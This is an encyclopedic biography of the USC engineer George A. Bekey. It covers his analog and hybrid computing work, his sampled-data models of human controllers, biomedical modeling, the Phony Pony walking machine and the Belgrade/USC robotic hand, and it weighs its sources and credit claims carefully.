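# George A. Bekey: engineer and founder of robotics research at USC

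## Education, career and professional offices

George Albert Bekey (19 June 1928 – 17 October 2024) was an American engineer who taught for forty years at the University of Southern California (USC) in Los Angeles and founded its robotics research. Engineers know him for early walking machines and mechanical hands, and for mathematical models of people steering vehicles. In retirement he took up robot ethics, the study of moral, legal and social questions about building and using robots.

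In *From Humble Beginnings to Global Prominence*, the abstract of a talk that USC posted after his death, Bekey (2025) described his research as "wanderings" from human-machine systems to hybrid computing (linking an analog and a digital computer so that each does the part of a calculation it does best), then to biological control systems and finally to robotics. The actual order was a little less neat, since he helped build a four-legged walking machine in 1966, four years after arriving at USC. He also wrote of common threads, one of which is probably that a driver in a lane, a breathing lung and a robot's leg are all systems that keep correcting themselves.

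### Early life and the analog computer years

Bekey was born in Bratislava to an engineer and a chemist and grew up in Prague. His secular Jewish family escaped by train in 1938 with forged papers that the conductor never checked. Ballon and Yortsos, in their memorial tribute for the National Academy of Engineering, call it the last train out of the city. The family spent five years in Bolivia, where Bekey and his younger brother Ivan attended a school run by American Methodists, and then joined surviving relatives in California.

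Bekey earned a bachelor's degree in electrical engineering at the University of California, Berkeley, in 1950, then a master's in engineering at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), in 1952 and a doctorate there in 1962. Between his two UCLA degrees, he worked in industry, mostly with analog computers.

To solve an equation on an analog computer, an engineer builds a circuit whose voltages obey the same equation as, say, the pitch angle of an aircraft, then reads the answer as a curve. UCLA's engineering department ran four analog computers in 1951, including a mechanical and an electrical differential analyzer, and opened them to students and local industry, according to Radio & Television News' *Analog Computers* (1951). It is a reasonable guess, but only a guess, that Bekey trained on them.

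By 1957 Bekey managed the Los Angeles Computation Center of Beckman Instruments, which had been building commercial analog computers since at least 1953. His manual from January of that year, *Instructions, Preparing Problems for Solution on an Analog Computer* (Bekey, 1957), survives. Preparation was the skilled part of the job, because the engineer had to rewrite the equations as a chain of integrations and then scale every quantity so that no voltage exceeded the machine's range. In autumn 1957 the center was finishing its second series of free courses on the theory and operation of the machines. Twelve companies and government departments had sent people, including Douglas Aircraft, Hughes, Northrop, the Rand Corporation and the Navy's ordnance arm.

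According to the Computer History Museum's *Analog Goes Electronic*, aerospace firms were the first buyers of large electronic analog computers. One Beckman machine, 60 feet long, went to Indianapolis to help General Motors' Allison division design jet engines. Beckman eventually left the business because the machines cost too much and took too long to customize. Before USC, Bekey also worked for the aerospace contractor Space Technology Laboratories, later TRW Systems, and he was still consulting there around 1970.

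### Feedback control

Aircraft, missiles and jet engines all need feedback control, as does everything Bekey worked on afterwards. Feedback control means measuring the gap between what a system does and what it is meant to do, and acting to reduce that gap.

A person in a shower wants water at 38 °C but feels 30, a gap of 8 degrees. The bather turns the tap, feels the water again and makes another correction. If each turn changes the temperature by *K* times the gap, a gap of *e* becomes (1 − *K*)*e* after one turn. Engineers call *K* the gain, and it measures how strongly the bather reacts. With *K* = 0.5, the gap shrinks from 8 degrees to 4, then 2, then 1. With *K* = 1, it disappears in one turn. With *K* = 1.5, the water alternates between too hot and too cold but eventually settles at 38 °C. With any *K* above 2, each correction makes the gap larger.

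Now make the pipe longer, so that the water the bather feels is one step out of date. Each new gap is then the current gap minus *K* times the previous one:

*e*ₙ₊₁ = *e*ₙ − *K e*ₙ₋₁

The gain of 1 that was perfect before now produces a cycle of temperatures that repeats endlessly: 30, 38, 46, 46, 38, 30, 30, and so on. A lower gain, *K* = 0.5, still reaches the target temperature.

The same reaction can be right or useless depending on how late it comes. A pilot or driver has the same problem as the bather, except that the delay comes from eyes, nerves and muscles instead of the pipe. An engineer has to know how strongly and how late people react before putting a person and a machine in one control loop.

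### Forty years at USC

Zohrab Kaprielian, an electrical engineer who later became dean and then provost, hired Bekey in 1962. As Bekey recalls in *Creating a Vision*, an excerpt from his 2015 history of the engineering school, the department officially had an acting chair at the time, but Kaprielian, only an associate professor, conducted the interview and made the offer. He planned to turn a little-known teaching school into a research school by recruiting in fields where UCLA and the California Institute of Technology were not especially strong. Bekey credits him with the school's whole transformation. The account reads like a participant's history, but Bekey knew firsthand who hired him.

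USC's retired-faculty profile, *George Bekey*, gives the dates of Bekey's posts. He started as an assistant professor of electrical engineering, and became an associate professor in 1964 and a full professor in 1969. He chaired electrical engineering from 1978 to 1982 and computer science from 1984 to 1989, and was associate dean for research from 1997 to 2001. In 2002 he stopped working full-time but stayed on part-time for a while. While at USC, he got a hybrid computing laboratory established, helped found the biomedical engineering department and started the Robotics Research Laboratory.

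Bekey ran two departments in turn, which is unusual. In 1999 USC recognized this breadth by naming him a University Professor, a title for people whose work spans several disciplines. Fewer than twenty USC faculty had ever held it. The university also awarded him its Presidential Medallion in 2000.

Bekey supervised about 40 doctoral students, though sources differ on the exact number. USC Viterbi's *Bekey @ 80* (2008), the engineering school's report of his birthday symposium, gives 40. Ballon and Yortsos give 42, and Paul (2022), in *Bekey Changed My Life*, gives 43. Bekey had left full-time work six years before the count of 40, so the later, higher figures probably reflect different views of whom to include, with few if any new graduates. *George A. Bekey, Ph.D*, in the crowd-sourced genealogy Academic Tree, lists 37 names, from Samuel Brainin in 1966 to James Montgomery and Stergios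 Roumeliotis in 2000. Eight are from the 1960s, eight from the 1970s, nine from the 1980s and ten from the 1990s, so he did not stop supervising while he chaired departments.

Bekey's students call themselves the Bekey Tribe, a name that goes back to dinners he and his wife Shirley began giving in 1984. Ayanna Howard, who finished in 1999 and became dean of engineering at Ohio State University, remembers him climbing on a table in a graduate class to act out how a cat walks. Arvin Agah (1994) became dean of engineering at the University of Kansas. Gaurav Sukhatme (1997) went on to lead USC's School of Advanced Computing.

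Robert Sclabassi was among the people Bekey helped most, though he was not Bekey's own doctoral student. Around 1970 Sclabassi had four children under six and a job at Space Technology Laboratories, and he was close to dropping out of his doctoral program. Bekey, who knew him from the company and had taught him in a few classes, phoned unprompted to ask whether he would like a fellowship that was about to become available. Sclabassi finished in 1971, later earned a medical degree, and in 2020 helped fund a doctoral fellowship in Bekey's name, which had its first ten holders in 2021. Paul wrote the article to celebrate that fellowship, so nobody in it criticizes Bekey, but Sclabassi's memory of the call is specific even after fifty years.

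### The robotics society and its journals

Bekey was among the founders of the Robotics and Automation Society of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), the largest professional body in his field, and was the first editor of the society's research journal, the *IEEE Transactions on Robotics and Automation*. He was later the society's president, from 1996 to 1998 according to USC. Other lists give 1996–97, probably for the same two-year term.

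The second journal he founded, *Autonomous Robots*, had a narrower scope. It first appeared in March 1994 and opened with a two-page editorial by Bekey titled "Another Journal is born". The contents list for *Autonomous Robots, Volume 1* in dblp, a computer science bibliography, is a good guide to what he wanted to publish. Rodney Brooks and Lynn Andrea Stein wrote on "building brains for bodies", Tucker Balch and Ronald Arkin on communication among teams of robots, Huosheng Hu and Michael Brady on avoiding obstacles by calculating probabilities, and Michele Rucci and Paolo Dario on how a robot might develop movement guided by touch. The fifth paper was about using vision to grasp an object floating free in orbit when signals arrive after a long delay. None of the papers in the issue was about factory arms that repeat a fixed program.

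While he was editing the journal, Bekey defined a robot as a machine that "senses, thinks and acts." In *On autonomous robots*, Bekey (2001) distinguished robots from software agents by saying that robots have bodies and live in the real world, "subject both to the joys and sorrows" of it. In the ordinary sense, an autonomous robot is a machine that senses its surroundings and acts for some time without a person directing each step.

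The journal's second issue is dated June 1995, fifteen months after the first. The National Library of Medicine's catalog record, *Autonomous robots*, lists it as a quarterly only from that year, under the Dutch publisher Kluwer. Bekey edited the journal until 2007.

### Honors

The wording of Bekey's honors reflects the change in his reputation. The IEEE made him a Fellow in 1972 for hybrid computation, man–machine systems and biomedical engineering, with no mention of robots, although the walking machine was by then several years old. In 1989 the National Academy of Engineering elected him for pioneering computer science "contributing to" three other fields: robotics, biomedical engineering and the study of people and machines working as one system.

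That is how USC now gives the citation. USC Viterbi's *IEEE Gives Highest Robotics Honor to George Bekey* (2005) quoted it without "contributing to", which made it a list of four fields. In the fuller version, the Academy honored him for computing that other fields could use, which fairly describes most of his work up to then.

By 2005 Bekey was being cited for robotics alone. That year he won the IEEE's Technical Field Award in Robotics and Automation. USC announced that he was the first academic to receive it, which is true but a small distinction, because the IEEE had given the award only three times. UCLA also gave him a prize for alumni in academic life, according to USC Viterbi's *Bekey Wins UCLA Engineering Honor* (2005). The Engineering and Technology History Wiki's biography, *George A. Bekey*, also lists an IEEE Third Millennium Medal and the robotics society's award for distinguished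 service.

### The international robotics assessment

After retiring from full-time teaching, Bekey chaired a six-member panel that compared American robotics with robotics in other countries. The World Technology Evaluation Center (WTEC), a nonprofit that carries out such comparisons, ran the study for the National Science Foundation and NASA, with the National Institutes of Health as a smaller partner. Bekey (2008) reported in *The Status of Robotics* that the panel visited more than 50 laboratories in 2004 and 2005. Biographies such as Robohub's *History and outlook with George Bekey and Rodney Brooks* (2012) date the assessment to 2005–2006, which matches its publication better than the laboratory visits.

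Bekey presented the results at the National Science Foundation on 16 September 2005, alongside an exhibition of working robots. The panel found no overall leader. It put the United States ahead in outdoor navigation, robot software architecture, and space and defense applications, and Japan and Korea ahead in humanoid robots. It also warned that the United States, unlike Japan and Korea, had no national robotics program.

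Coverage of the study emphasized different findings. *Robotics*, an overview from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), began its account with the areas where the United States led. Wired News emphasized underfunding in its headline, which a robotics blogger repeated in *WTEC* (2005). The blogger thought the findings were worthwhile but found the lecture dry and some of the slides illegible. Bekey climbed on tables when teaching his students, but he was evidently more restrained with federal sponsors. The full study appeared as a book, *Robotics* (Bekey and others, 2008), which covers Japan, South Korea, Australia and Western Europe.

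### Last years

Bekey had moved to the central California coast, where he taught biomedical engineering part-time at California Polytechnic State University in San Luis Obispo, along with a continuing-education course on world religions. His textbook *Autonomous Robots* appeared in 2005. His USC home page, *George A. Bekey, Ph.D* (Bekey, 2008), listed his three specialties as robot ethics, human-robot interaction and medical robotics. He worked on robot ethics with colleagues at Cal Poly during these years.

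Bekey died on 17 October 2024, according to Ballon and Yortsos. USC's robotics center posted its notice, Korkmaz's (2024) *In Memoriam*, the next day. The obituary in the robotics society's magazine, *In Memoriam* by Amato, Arbib and colleagues (2025), also gives 2024 as the year of his death. Seven people wrote it, including Sukhatme and Brooks, who had written for the first issue of *Autonomous Robots*. Some sources wrongly say Bekey died in 2020, but he gave an interview in 2021, and Paul described him as alive at 94 in July 2022.

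## Models of human controllers, hybrid computing and biomedical engineering

Bekey's first research at USC was on how people control machines. A human operator model is a set of equations that predicts the hand movements a person makes in response to what they see while steering a machine. Engineers needed such a model to calculate whether an aircraft would fly steadily under a pilot's control.

### The tracking task

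The standard experiment reduces steering to one dimension. A person moves a stick to keep a spot or needle on a center mark while a random-looking signal keeps pushing it away. Engineers call this compensatory tracking. The display shows only the error, so the person cannot tell whether the target has moved or their own last correction was wrong. In pursuit tracking, the display shows the target and the person's response separately, and people do better, especially with fast targets.

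*The Human Operator in Control Systems* (Bekey, 1969), a tutorial written under a NASA grant, traces research on human controllers to tank turrets and antiaircraft guns in the Second World War. In 1947, the British engineer Arnold Tustin studied gun-turret control and split the gunner's hand movements into a part that a linear equation could predict from the input and the rest, which he called the remnant.

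The Americans Duane McRuer and Ezra Krendel developed this approach into the model that the aerospace industry adopted. In one common form, it is

*G*(*s*) = *K* *e*^(−*τs*) (1 + *T*_L *s*) / [(1 + *T*_I *s*)(1 + *T*_N *s*)]

*G* converts the error a person sees into the movement they make, and multiplying by *s* means taking a rate of change. *K* is the gain, *τ* is the reaction delay, and *T*_N is the sluggishness of nerves and muscles. *T*_L measures how much the person anticipates from the error's rate of change, and *T*_I measures how much they smooth the error. The model is continuous, meaning that the person takes in the error at every instant and responds to all of it after a fixed delay.

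### The 1962 sampled-data model

In *The Human Operator as a Sampled-Data System*, Bekey (1962) proposed a model in which a person takes in information at separate moments, rather than continuously, and guesses in between. He wrote his UCLA dissertation on the same subject that year.

In the model, the operator reads the error *e* once every *T* seconds. Between readings the operator has to act on something, and the simplest choice is to keep using the last value, which engineers call a zero-order hold. A first-order hold instead draws a straight line through the last two readings and extends it:

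output = *e*(*nT*) + [*e*(*nT*) − *e*((*n*−1)*T*)] (*t* − *nT*)/*T*

Here *nT* is the time of the latest reading and *t* is any time before the next one. For example, suppose the operator looks every 0.4 seconds and sees an error of 2 centimeters, then 3. The error has grown by 1 centimeter in one interval, so the operator assumes it will keep growing at that rate. After another 0.2 seconds the estimate is 3 + 1 × 0.5 = 3.5 centimeters, and just before the next look it is 4. If the target has turned back and the true error is 2.5 at that look, the estimate drops from 4 to 2.5 and then begins to decrease.

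This estimate then passes through a continuous part, similar to the McRuer–Krendel equation, which represents the gain, the delay and the muscles. With a delay of 0.15 seconds, the hand would act on the 3.5-centimeter estimate 0.35 seconds after the look that produced it. The model therefore follows a steadily moving target well and overshoots when the target reverses.

Gaines (1969), in *Linear and Nonlinear Models of the Human Controller*, traces sampled-data models back to J. D. North in 1952, before Bekey's work. Lange (1965) gives the fullest independent account of Bekey's version in *Syntheses of a Model of the Human Operator*, an Imperial College London thesis on the same problem, and calls the study very thorough. Bekey compared several kinds of hold, including one that measured the error's rate of change directly, and tested them with an input made of ten sine waves.

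### The evidence for sampling

The idea of intermittent control came from psychology. In 1931 C. W. Telford found a "refractory phase", a short period after one stimulus when people are slow to respond to a second. Kenneth Craik noticed in the 1940s that people's tracking errors rose and fell about twice a second even when the target moved at random. He suggested that they looked, started a movement, and could not change it until it finished. Margaret Vince then found that if a target jumped twice within half a second, people reacted late to the second jump.

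The size of the effect was less certain. Later experimenters got normal reactions after gaps as short as 0.25 seconds, and Lange, who told trained subjects to respond as fast as they could, found a refractory period of at most 0.15 seconds.

Bekey had a second kind of evidence, because regular sampling adds extra frequencies to the output. If someone looks three times a second at an error that swings 0.5 times a second, their movements will contain the original rhythm and weaker copies at 2.5 and 3.5 swings a second, on either side of the sampling rate. Researchers who broke tracking errors down by frequency often found small unexplained peaks, and Bekey chose sampling intervals of 0.3 to 0.5 seconds to account for them.

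The model matched people poorly in the most important case, an ordinary continuous display. Lange reports that the peaks in the model and in the people did not convincingly correspond, and that people's averaged records did not always have peaks. The match improved when the display updated in steps, but such a display forced people to sample. The fitted first-order hold also needed a small amount of pure prediction, which is awkward in a model of someone with a reaction time. Bekey did not publish a figure for how closely the model followed a person's movements from moment to moment.

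In 1965, McRuer and colleagues reported further evidence against the idea that human controllers sample their input at regular intervals. They searched the remnant, the part of the controller's output that a linear model does not explain, and found no sign of the regular rhythm that a sampler should have left there.

Bekey and J. M. Biddle replied in the proceedings of a conference at USC (NASA, 1967). They built the sampled-data model on an analog computer and varied the interval between samples randomly around an average of a third of a second. A standard deviation of 7 percent, about 23 milliseconds, was enough to shrink the peaks that indicate sampling. At 17 percent, it was hard to tell that the model sampled at all. The absence of peaks therefore did not rule out sampling. But the experiment involved no human subjects, and it defended the hypothesis partly by undermining the best test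 of it.

Merritt and Bekey (1967), in *An Asynchronous Pulse-Amplitude Pulse-Width Model of the Human Operator*, went further and removed the model's fixed clock. Their subject used a stick to set the acceleration of a simulated vehicle. Such a vehicle responds sluggishly, and people control it with separate jabs of the stick. In the model, the operator lets the vehicle coast while the error is small or already shrinking fast enough. Otherwise, the operator decides to act and about 0.2 seconds later produces a pulse whose height depends on the error and its rate of change a moment earlier.

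The evidence came from three minutes of analyzed tracking by one person with about 20 hours of training. The model's error in pulse height had a standard deviation of about 40 percent. Many of the real pulses came less than 0.2 seconds apart, too close for each to be a separate decision, and Merritt and Bekey suspected that the subject was producing short prepared sequences.

### Fitting the models to data

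Comparing the continuous and sampled-data models fairly required fitting each as well as possible to the same data. This fitting, called parameter identification, finds the values of a model's parameters that make its output match measured behavior.

C. B. Neal, then Bekey's co-author and a doctoral student at USC, did so with recordings from McRuer's company, Systems Technology. The paper appeared in the conference proceedings that NASA (1970) published. Neal and Bekey started with a guess at the parameters, such as gain and delay. They ran the model with one parameter slightly raised and then slightly lowered, and scored each run by squaring the gap between the model's output and the person's and adding it up over time. If raising the gain gave a score of 46 and lowering it gave 50, to take made-up numbers, the gain should go up. In symbols, the next value of a parameter *x* is

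*x*ₙ₊₁ = *x*ₙ + (*A*/*n*)(*J*₋ − *J*₊)/*c*ₙ

where *J*₊ and *J*₋ are the scores with the parameter raised and lowered, *c*ₙ is the size of the test change, and *A* is a constant. Dividing by *n*, the number of the trial, makes the corrections smaller as the search goes on, so that noise in the data does not keep throwing it off. Neal and Bekey could fit the interval between looks in the same way as the gain.

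| Model | Mismatch score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Continuous, with Systems Technology's own parameter values | 99,634 |
| Continuous, refitted | 94,105 |
| Sampled-data with zero-order hold | 101,114 |
| Sampled-data with an extra filter | 89,075 |
| Continuous with an extra filter | 62,034 |

The continuous model performed better in both like-for-like comparisons, by about 30 percent in the second. Neal and Bekey concluded that it represented the human operator better than a comparable sampled-data model, a result that counted against Bekey's own 1962 proposal.

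The test was narrow, with scores from only 29.4 seconds of one recording. When Neal and Bekey tried later stretches, one parameter fell to almost half its earlier value. They also tested a sampler with a fixed interval, an idea Bekey had by then stopped believing in.

Other sampling models did better. Lange's model sampled the error's position and speed about every 0.15 seconds, and Gaines reports correlations of 0.98 to 0.99 between its output and the operators'. Gaines thought its movements looked far more human than those of a linear model. He also pointed out that researchers had favored constant sampling rates because the mathematics for them existed, although constant rates did not fit the data.

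His main complaint about the continuous models was that their parameters could change greatly with the vehicle even if the person's strategy stayed the same. Still, the models worked well for the aircraft that designers most wanted to build. Tests by I. A. M. Hall had shown that pilots' behavior was closest to linear in the aircraft they liked best.

Researchers still use the idea of intermittent control. Gawthrop, Gollee and Loram (2014), in *Intermittent Control in Man and Machine*, see strong experimental evidence for it in some human control systems, and their model acts in response to events, not at fixed times. In a related paper, *Refractoriness in Sustained Visuo-Manual Control*, a new correction has to wait until a minimum time has passed and the error exceeds a threshold, which is close to Merritt and Bekey's idea. Gollee, Gawthrop and colleagues (2017), in *Visuo-manual tracking*,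 report periods of 0.2 to 0.5 seconds in which people do not respond to new information. Bekey's intervals of 0.3 to 0.5 seconds fall within this range, though later models have dropped his assumption that sampling is regular. The 2017 paper also asks whether irregular sampling could explain the remnant, a long-standing puzzle, without random noise in the senses and muscles.

### Why keep a person in the loop

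Bekey's 1969 tutorial is mostly about design and covers the continuous models at greater length than his own. It divides reaction delay into time spent in the retina, the nerves and the brain. The delay is easy to measure when a target jumps once, but not in continuous tracking, because nobody can tell which movement is a response to which stimulus.

Like the bather in the shower, a pilot has to react less strongly when the delay is longer. In the simplest case, the error shrinks at a rate of *K* times what it was *τ* seconds ago, and the loop is stable only while *Kτ* is less than π/2, or about 1.57. With a delay of 0.2 seconds, *K* can be almost 8 per second, but with 0.3 seconds it has to stay below about 5.2. Pilots who exceed the limit in a real aircraft correct each swing too late and make the next one bigger, which engineers call pilot-induced oscillation. Bekey wrote that in some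 cases the cure is to let go of the controls and wait for the air and the aircraft's own design to damp the motion.

Designers can prevent some of this trouble with displays that reduce the pilot's mental work. To follow a target moving at constant speed, for instance, the operator may have to build up a correction over time and also anticipate, which takes long practice. A "quickened" display adds the error's rate of change to the error, so the needle shows where the error is heading. A predictor display uses a fast computer model of the vehicle to show its future path, and had worked well for submarine dives.

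Henry Birmingham and Franklin Taylor argued in 1954 that, ideally, the person should only have to act as a simple amplifier. Bekey noted the objection that an amplifier is cheaper than a person.

Bekey argued that human controllers were valuable because they could adapt. A jet pilot whose stabilizing system failed could change strategy within two to five seconds. People could also pick out faint signals from noise and watch for events too rare and varied to program for. A person could plan, guess, or "react, with his usual cussedness, in an unpredictable manner." Bekey did not claim that autopilots could never do these things, and he admitted that, except in simple cases, nobody could yet quantify how useful a person was compared with an automatic controller.

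Bekey adapted the tutorial's long table comparing people with machines from a 1961 handbook chapter by John Lyman and Lawrence Fogel. They rated people as poor at calculation but light, inexpensive for their complexity and able to run on less than 100 watts. They thought machines had almost no capacity for creative or inductive work. That entry is out of date, since AI systems now generalize from examples and prove new theorems.

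### Hybrid computing

Fitting a model takes many runs, and in the 1960s each run was tedious. In Merritt and Bekey's experiment, an analog computer simulated the vehicle while a tape recorder recorded the signals. The researchers later converted the tape to numbers, 40 per second, and had the important ones punched on cards for analysis on a digital computer.

A hybrid computer connects an analog computer directly to a digital one. The analog circuits solve the model's differential equations simultaneously while receiving the same input as the human subject. At the end of the run, a converter turns the relevant voltages into numbers. The digital computer calculates how far the model's output was from the person's, selects which parameters to change, and sends the new settings back to the analog circuits for another run.

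Granino Korn's *Progress of Analog/Hybrid Computation* (1966) describes machines that could run a complete simulation as many as 2,000 times a second in this way. The digital part had to make decisions only once per run, so a small computer was enough. Korn, who built such machines at the University of Arizona, valued them because an engineer could change a setting and see the effect on a thousand trials within about a second. A digital computer took overnight to produce the same data.

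Other hybrid computers split a single simulation between their digital and analog sides. In a spaceflight problem, the digital side could calculate the long, slow trajectory, which needed accuracy, while the analog side simulated the vehicle's rapid movements.

Bekey and Walter Karplus of UCLA wrote the textbook *Hybrid Computation* in 1968. The digital machine associated with Bekey's hybrid work at USC was an IBM 360/44, a model designed for scientific use, and a napkin served as the letter of intent.

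Hybrid computers were already in trouble when the book came out. Korn observed that they combined the strengths of analog and digital computers but also their weaknesses, with imprecision on the analog side and delays on the digital side. To keep the error of a fast analog computation at 5,000 cycles per second below 0.2 percent, all the switches had to start within 65 billionths of a second of each other. Large hybrids were also expensive and hard to program.

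Digital computers were getting faster and cheaper, and by 1966 small ones cost less than $20,000. They could store very large and very small numbers in the same calculation, so users no longer had to scale voltages, as Bekey had taught Beckman's customers to do in the 1950s. Several people could share one machine from separate terminals, so the analog computer was also losing its advantage of immediate response. Flight simulators for training were already digital, and Korn expected engineering simulators to follow. In 1969 Bekey also expected more digital simulation, though he still saw a place for hybrid computers.

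### Biomedical engineering

The fitting method could also be used with other hardware and with subjects who were not pilots. At the 1967 USC conference, which Bekey organized with Roger Winblade of NASA, several speakers had moved from modeling whole operators to modeling their muscles and nerves. Gyan Agarwal, Lawrence Stark and colleagues, for example, had a subject turn a handle back and forth, used a motor to twist it suddenly, and recorded how the forearm responded. They then described the arm with three numbers, for inertia, friction and springiness.

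The estimated inertia of the forearm was at least twice as large when it turned one way as when it turned the other. The bones weighed the same in both directions, so the estimate must also have included some effect of the muscles. In any model fitted to a living body, a parameter can match the data well without measuring the quantity it is named after.

Bekey applied the same approach to respiration. A very simple lung model shows how it works. The pressure needed to move air in is

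*P* = *R* × (flow) + *V*/*C*

where *V* is the volume of air added, *R* the resistance of the airways and *C* the compliance, or stretchiness, of the lungs. A doctor can measure pressure, flow and volume from outside, but not *R* and *C*. Suppose that at the end of a breath in, when the flow has stopped, the pressure is 5 units and the added volume 0.5 liters. Then *C* is 0.1. If halfway through the breath the volume was 0.25 liters, the flow 0.5 liters a second and the pressure 3.5, the stretch accounts for 2.5 units and the airways for the other 1, so *R* is 2. Real measurements are noisy and real lungs more complicated, so researchers fit the whole breath by repeated adjustment, as Neal and Bekey did with tracking. The result can tell a stiff lung from a blocked airway.

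Breathing is also a feedback loop, since the body senses carbon dioxide in the blood and breathes harder when there is too much. An engineer who had studied pilots would recognize the delay as blood travels from the lungs to the sensors.

Bekey helped found USC's biomedical engineering department, which grew out of this overlap between control engineering and physiology. His 1969 tutorial already listed tongue controls for paralyzed patients at Rancho Los Amigos Hospital near Los Angeles, and electrical signals picked up from muscles, among the ways a person could operate a machine.

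His other main biological subject was human gait, the order and timing in which a person lifts and places their feet. Smooth equations suit gait less naturally, because a foot is either on the ground or in the air. Bekey and his student Edward Angel had already tried modeling tracking with a finite-state controller, which switched between a few fixed actions according to rules triggered by the error and how fast it was changing. Gaines thought it reproduced many features of human hand movements, though Angel and Bekey had not measured how closely. Finite-state models also suited legs, including the mechanical ones Bekey was building with the Yugoslav engineer Rajko Tomović.

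## Building a robotics laboratory: walking machines, hands and robot teams

### The Phony Pony

Andrew Frank built a four-legged walking machine called the Phony Pony at USC in the 1960s as part of his doctoral work. Its legs were identical, each with a hip and a knee, and its motors were modified power drills. A horse's front legs differ a good deal from its back legs, and Bekey wrote in his 2005 book *Autonomous Robots* that visitors joked about engineers who could not tell one end of a horse from the other, and students made the joke more crudely.

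There were no microprocessors yet. By Bekey's account, a cable connected the machine to a minicomputer on the second floor of the building next door. The machine ran on a finite-state controller, the same kind of scheme as Angel and Bekey's tracking model. McGhee and Tomović had proposed such a controller as a model of human walking. For a single leg, a simplified version looks like this:

| State | Motor action | Signal that ends it |
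|---|---|---|
| Support | Hip turns backward, knee stays straight | Hip reaches its rear limit |
| Lift | Knee bends | Knee is bent far enough |
| Swing | Hip turns forward | Hip reaches its front limit |
| Lower | Knee straightens | Knee is straight |

During support the foot is on the ground, so turning the hip backward pushes the body forward. Another rule coordinates the legs, for example by keeping one foot down until another has landed. The controller needed only signals from the joints and contained no equations for the machine's weight or geometry, which is why such modest electronics could run it.

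Frank also worked with Robert McGhee, an engineer on the USC faculty, to develop the theory of "creeping" gaits, in which at least three feet are always on the ground. A four-legged machine that lifts its feet one at a time can do so in only six different orders. A gait is a cycle, so any foot can be counted as the first. If the left front foot is first, any of the other three can lift next, then either of the remaining two, then the last one, which gives 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 orders.

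Some of the six orders are more stable than others. When the left front foot lifts, the machine's center of mass has to stay inside the triangle formed by the other three feet, which means behind the line from the right front foot to the left hind foot. Moving the left hind foot forward first shifts that line forward and leaves more room behind it than moving the front foot first. Walking animals usually move a hind foot and then the front foot on the same side, and McGhee and Frank showed in 1968 that this order gives the largest margin of stability.

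A trot is harder, because two diagonally opposite feet lift together and the other two support the body along a line. The Phony Pony had wide feet and a sort of pelvis held by springs, which kept it upright. It could crawl, walk and trot very slowly. It could not canter or gallop, since those gaits take all four feet off the ground. It also could not detect footholds or obstacles, because its controller received only joint signals.

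### Who deserves the credit

Ballon and Yortsos call the Phony Pony the world's first four-legged walking machine and date it to 1966. USC ISI, a research institute, repeated the claim in 2026 in *For America's 250th, We Created Commemorative Stamps of Trojan Builders*, using "robot" instead of "machine".

According to Raibert (1986), in *Legged Robots*, a walking model appeared in about 1870, using a linkage designed by the Russian mathematician Pafnuty Chebyshev, but it could only repeat a fixed pattern of steps. In the mid-1960s, Ralph Mosher at General Electric built a four-legged truck that stood 11 feet tall and weighed 3,000 pounds. The driver controlled each of the truck's legs with one of his own arms or legs, and felt the resistance when it hit something. After about 20 hours of practice, Mosher could climb a stack of railroad ties with the truck and push a jeep out of the mud.

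Bekey's book makes the narrower claim that the Phony Pony was the first autonomous quadruped robot in the United States, which seems right if "autonomous" means that nobody was driving. It is less clear what the computer did. Raibert says that "simple digital logic" controlled the machine, and that McGhee's later group at Ohio State University was the first to control a walking machine successfully by computer, with a six-legged one in 1977. Both accounts could be true if the minicomputer did little more than switch between states, which wired circuits could also do.

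ETHW says Bekey "designed and built" America's first quadruped walking robots, and Robohub says much the same. But Bekey wrote that he chaired Frank's doctoral committee while McGhee and Tomović largely directed the work. Bekey and McGhee had obtained the National Science Foundation grant that brought Tomović to USC for a year, and Frank later spent a postdoctoral year with Tomović in Yugoslavia. McGhee discusses the Phony Pony as one of his own projects in an interview summarized in IEEE.tv's *Robotics History*. The Academy's tribute fairly says that Bekey "helped create" the robots. His own account is probably the most reliable, because he had good reason to claim the credit but gave most of it to others.

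Frank's dissertation and Raibert's table of milestones both give the year as 1968, so 1966 may refer to an early version.

Bekey also claimed that this was probably the first use of a finite-state controller for robot walking, though that claim has attracted less attention. The controller came about twenty years before Genghis, the six-legged robot from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that made simple reactive control famous. Raibert's table lists no earlier example.

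### Money, space and people

The Phony Pony did not lead directly to a robotics laboratory. USC names Bekey as a founder of its Robotics Research Laboratory, but USC, ETHW and Robohub give no founding date. The laboratory appears to date from the mid-1980s, because the first robotics award in Academic Tree's list of Bekey's grants is for equipment, in 1984–85. ETHW credits him with obtaining the laboratory's space and funding. He became chair of computer science in 1984, which may have helped him get the space.

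Much of the funding that followed was for manufacturing research. In 1987 Bekey and Michel Melkanoff of UCLA started a manufacturing and automation center with an initial budget of $1 million a year. The National Science Foundation supplied $400,000, companies another $400,000 and the state of California $200,000. According to the grant summary, the United States was slowly losing its manufacturing base. The center's projects included planning assembly by several robots and using robots with sensors to manufacture goods in a vacuum. Two years later, another grant paid for a parallel computer with 32 processors for robotics, computer vision and other research in the department.

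According to the USC Programmable Automation Laboratory's *History*, Aristides Requicha arrived from the University of Rochester in late 1986 and founded a group separate from Bekey's within a school-wide robotics institute. Bekey and Requicha later shared a grant for automatically designing the fixtures that hold parts in place during machining.

Bekey also recruited Maja Matarić, who studies how robots interact with people and each other. Gaurav Sukhatme became co-director of the Robotics Research Laboratory in 2002, the year Bekey stopped working full-time, according to ETHW's *Oral-History:Gaurav Sukhatme*. The laboratory now has two groups, the Interaction Lab and Sukhatme's Robotic Embedded Systems Lab.

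### The Belgrade/USC hand

Bekey kept working with Tomović, and in the 1980s they turned from legs to hands. The American and Yugoslav governments paid for the project through a joint fund. Grantome, a database of research grants, has the summary of a three-year renewal, apparently from 1988. Most of the money was in Yugoslav dinars and went to Tomović's institute in Novi Sad. The Americans received travel money, and the Yugoslavs received a modest dollar allowance for living in the United States.

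The result was a five-fingered hand meant mainly for grasping. *Control Architecture for the Belgrade/USC Hand* (Bekey, Tomovic and Zeljkovic, 1990) describes its control as "non-numerical", or reflex, control. The hand's control combined a decision made before contact with a reaction after it, whereas a conventional controller would calculate an angle for every joint.

Before the hand touched an object, the system chose a hand posture based on the object's shape, a step engineers call preshaping. It matched the object to a simple solid such as a cylinder, sphere or box, then used rules to choose a grasp for that shape and the task. Lifting a bottle calls for fingers curved around one side and the thumb opposite, while a pencil is held with the tips of the thumb and fingers. People also open their hands to roughly the right shape while still reaching for an object.

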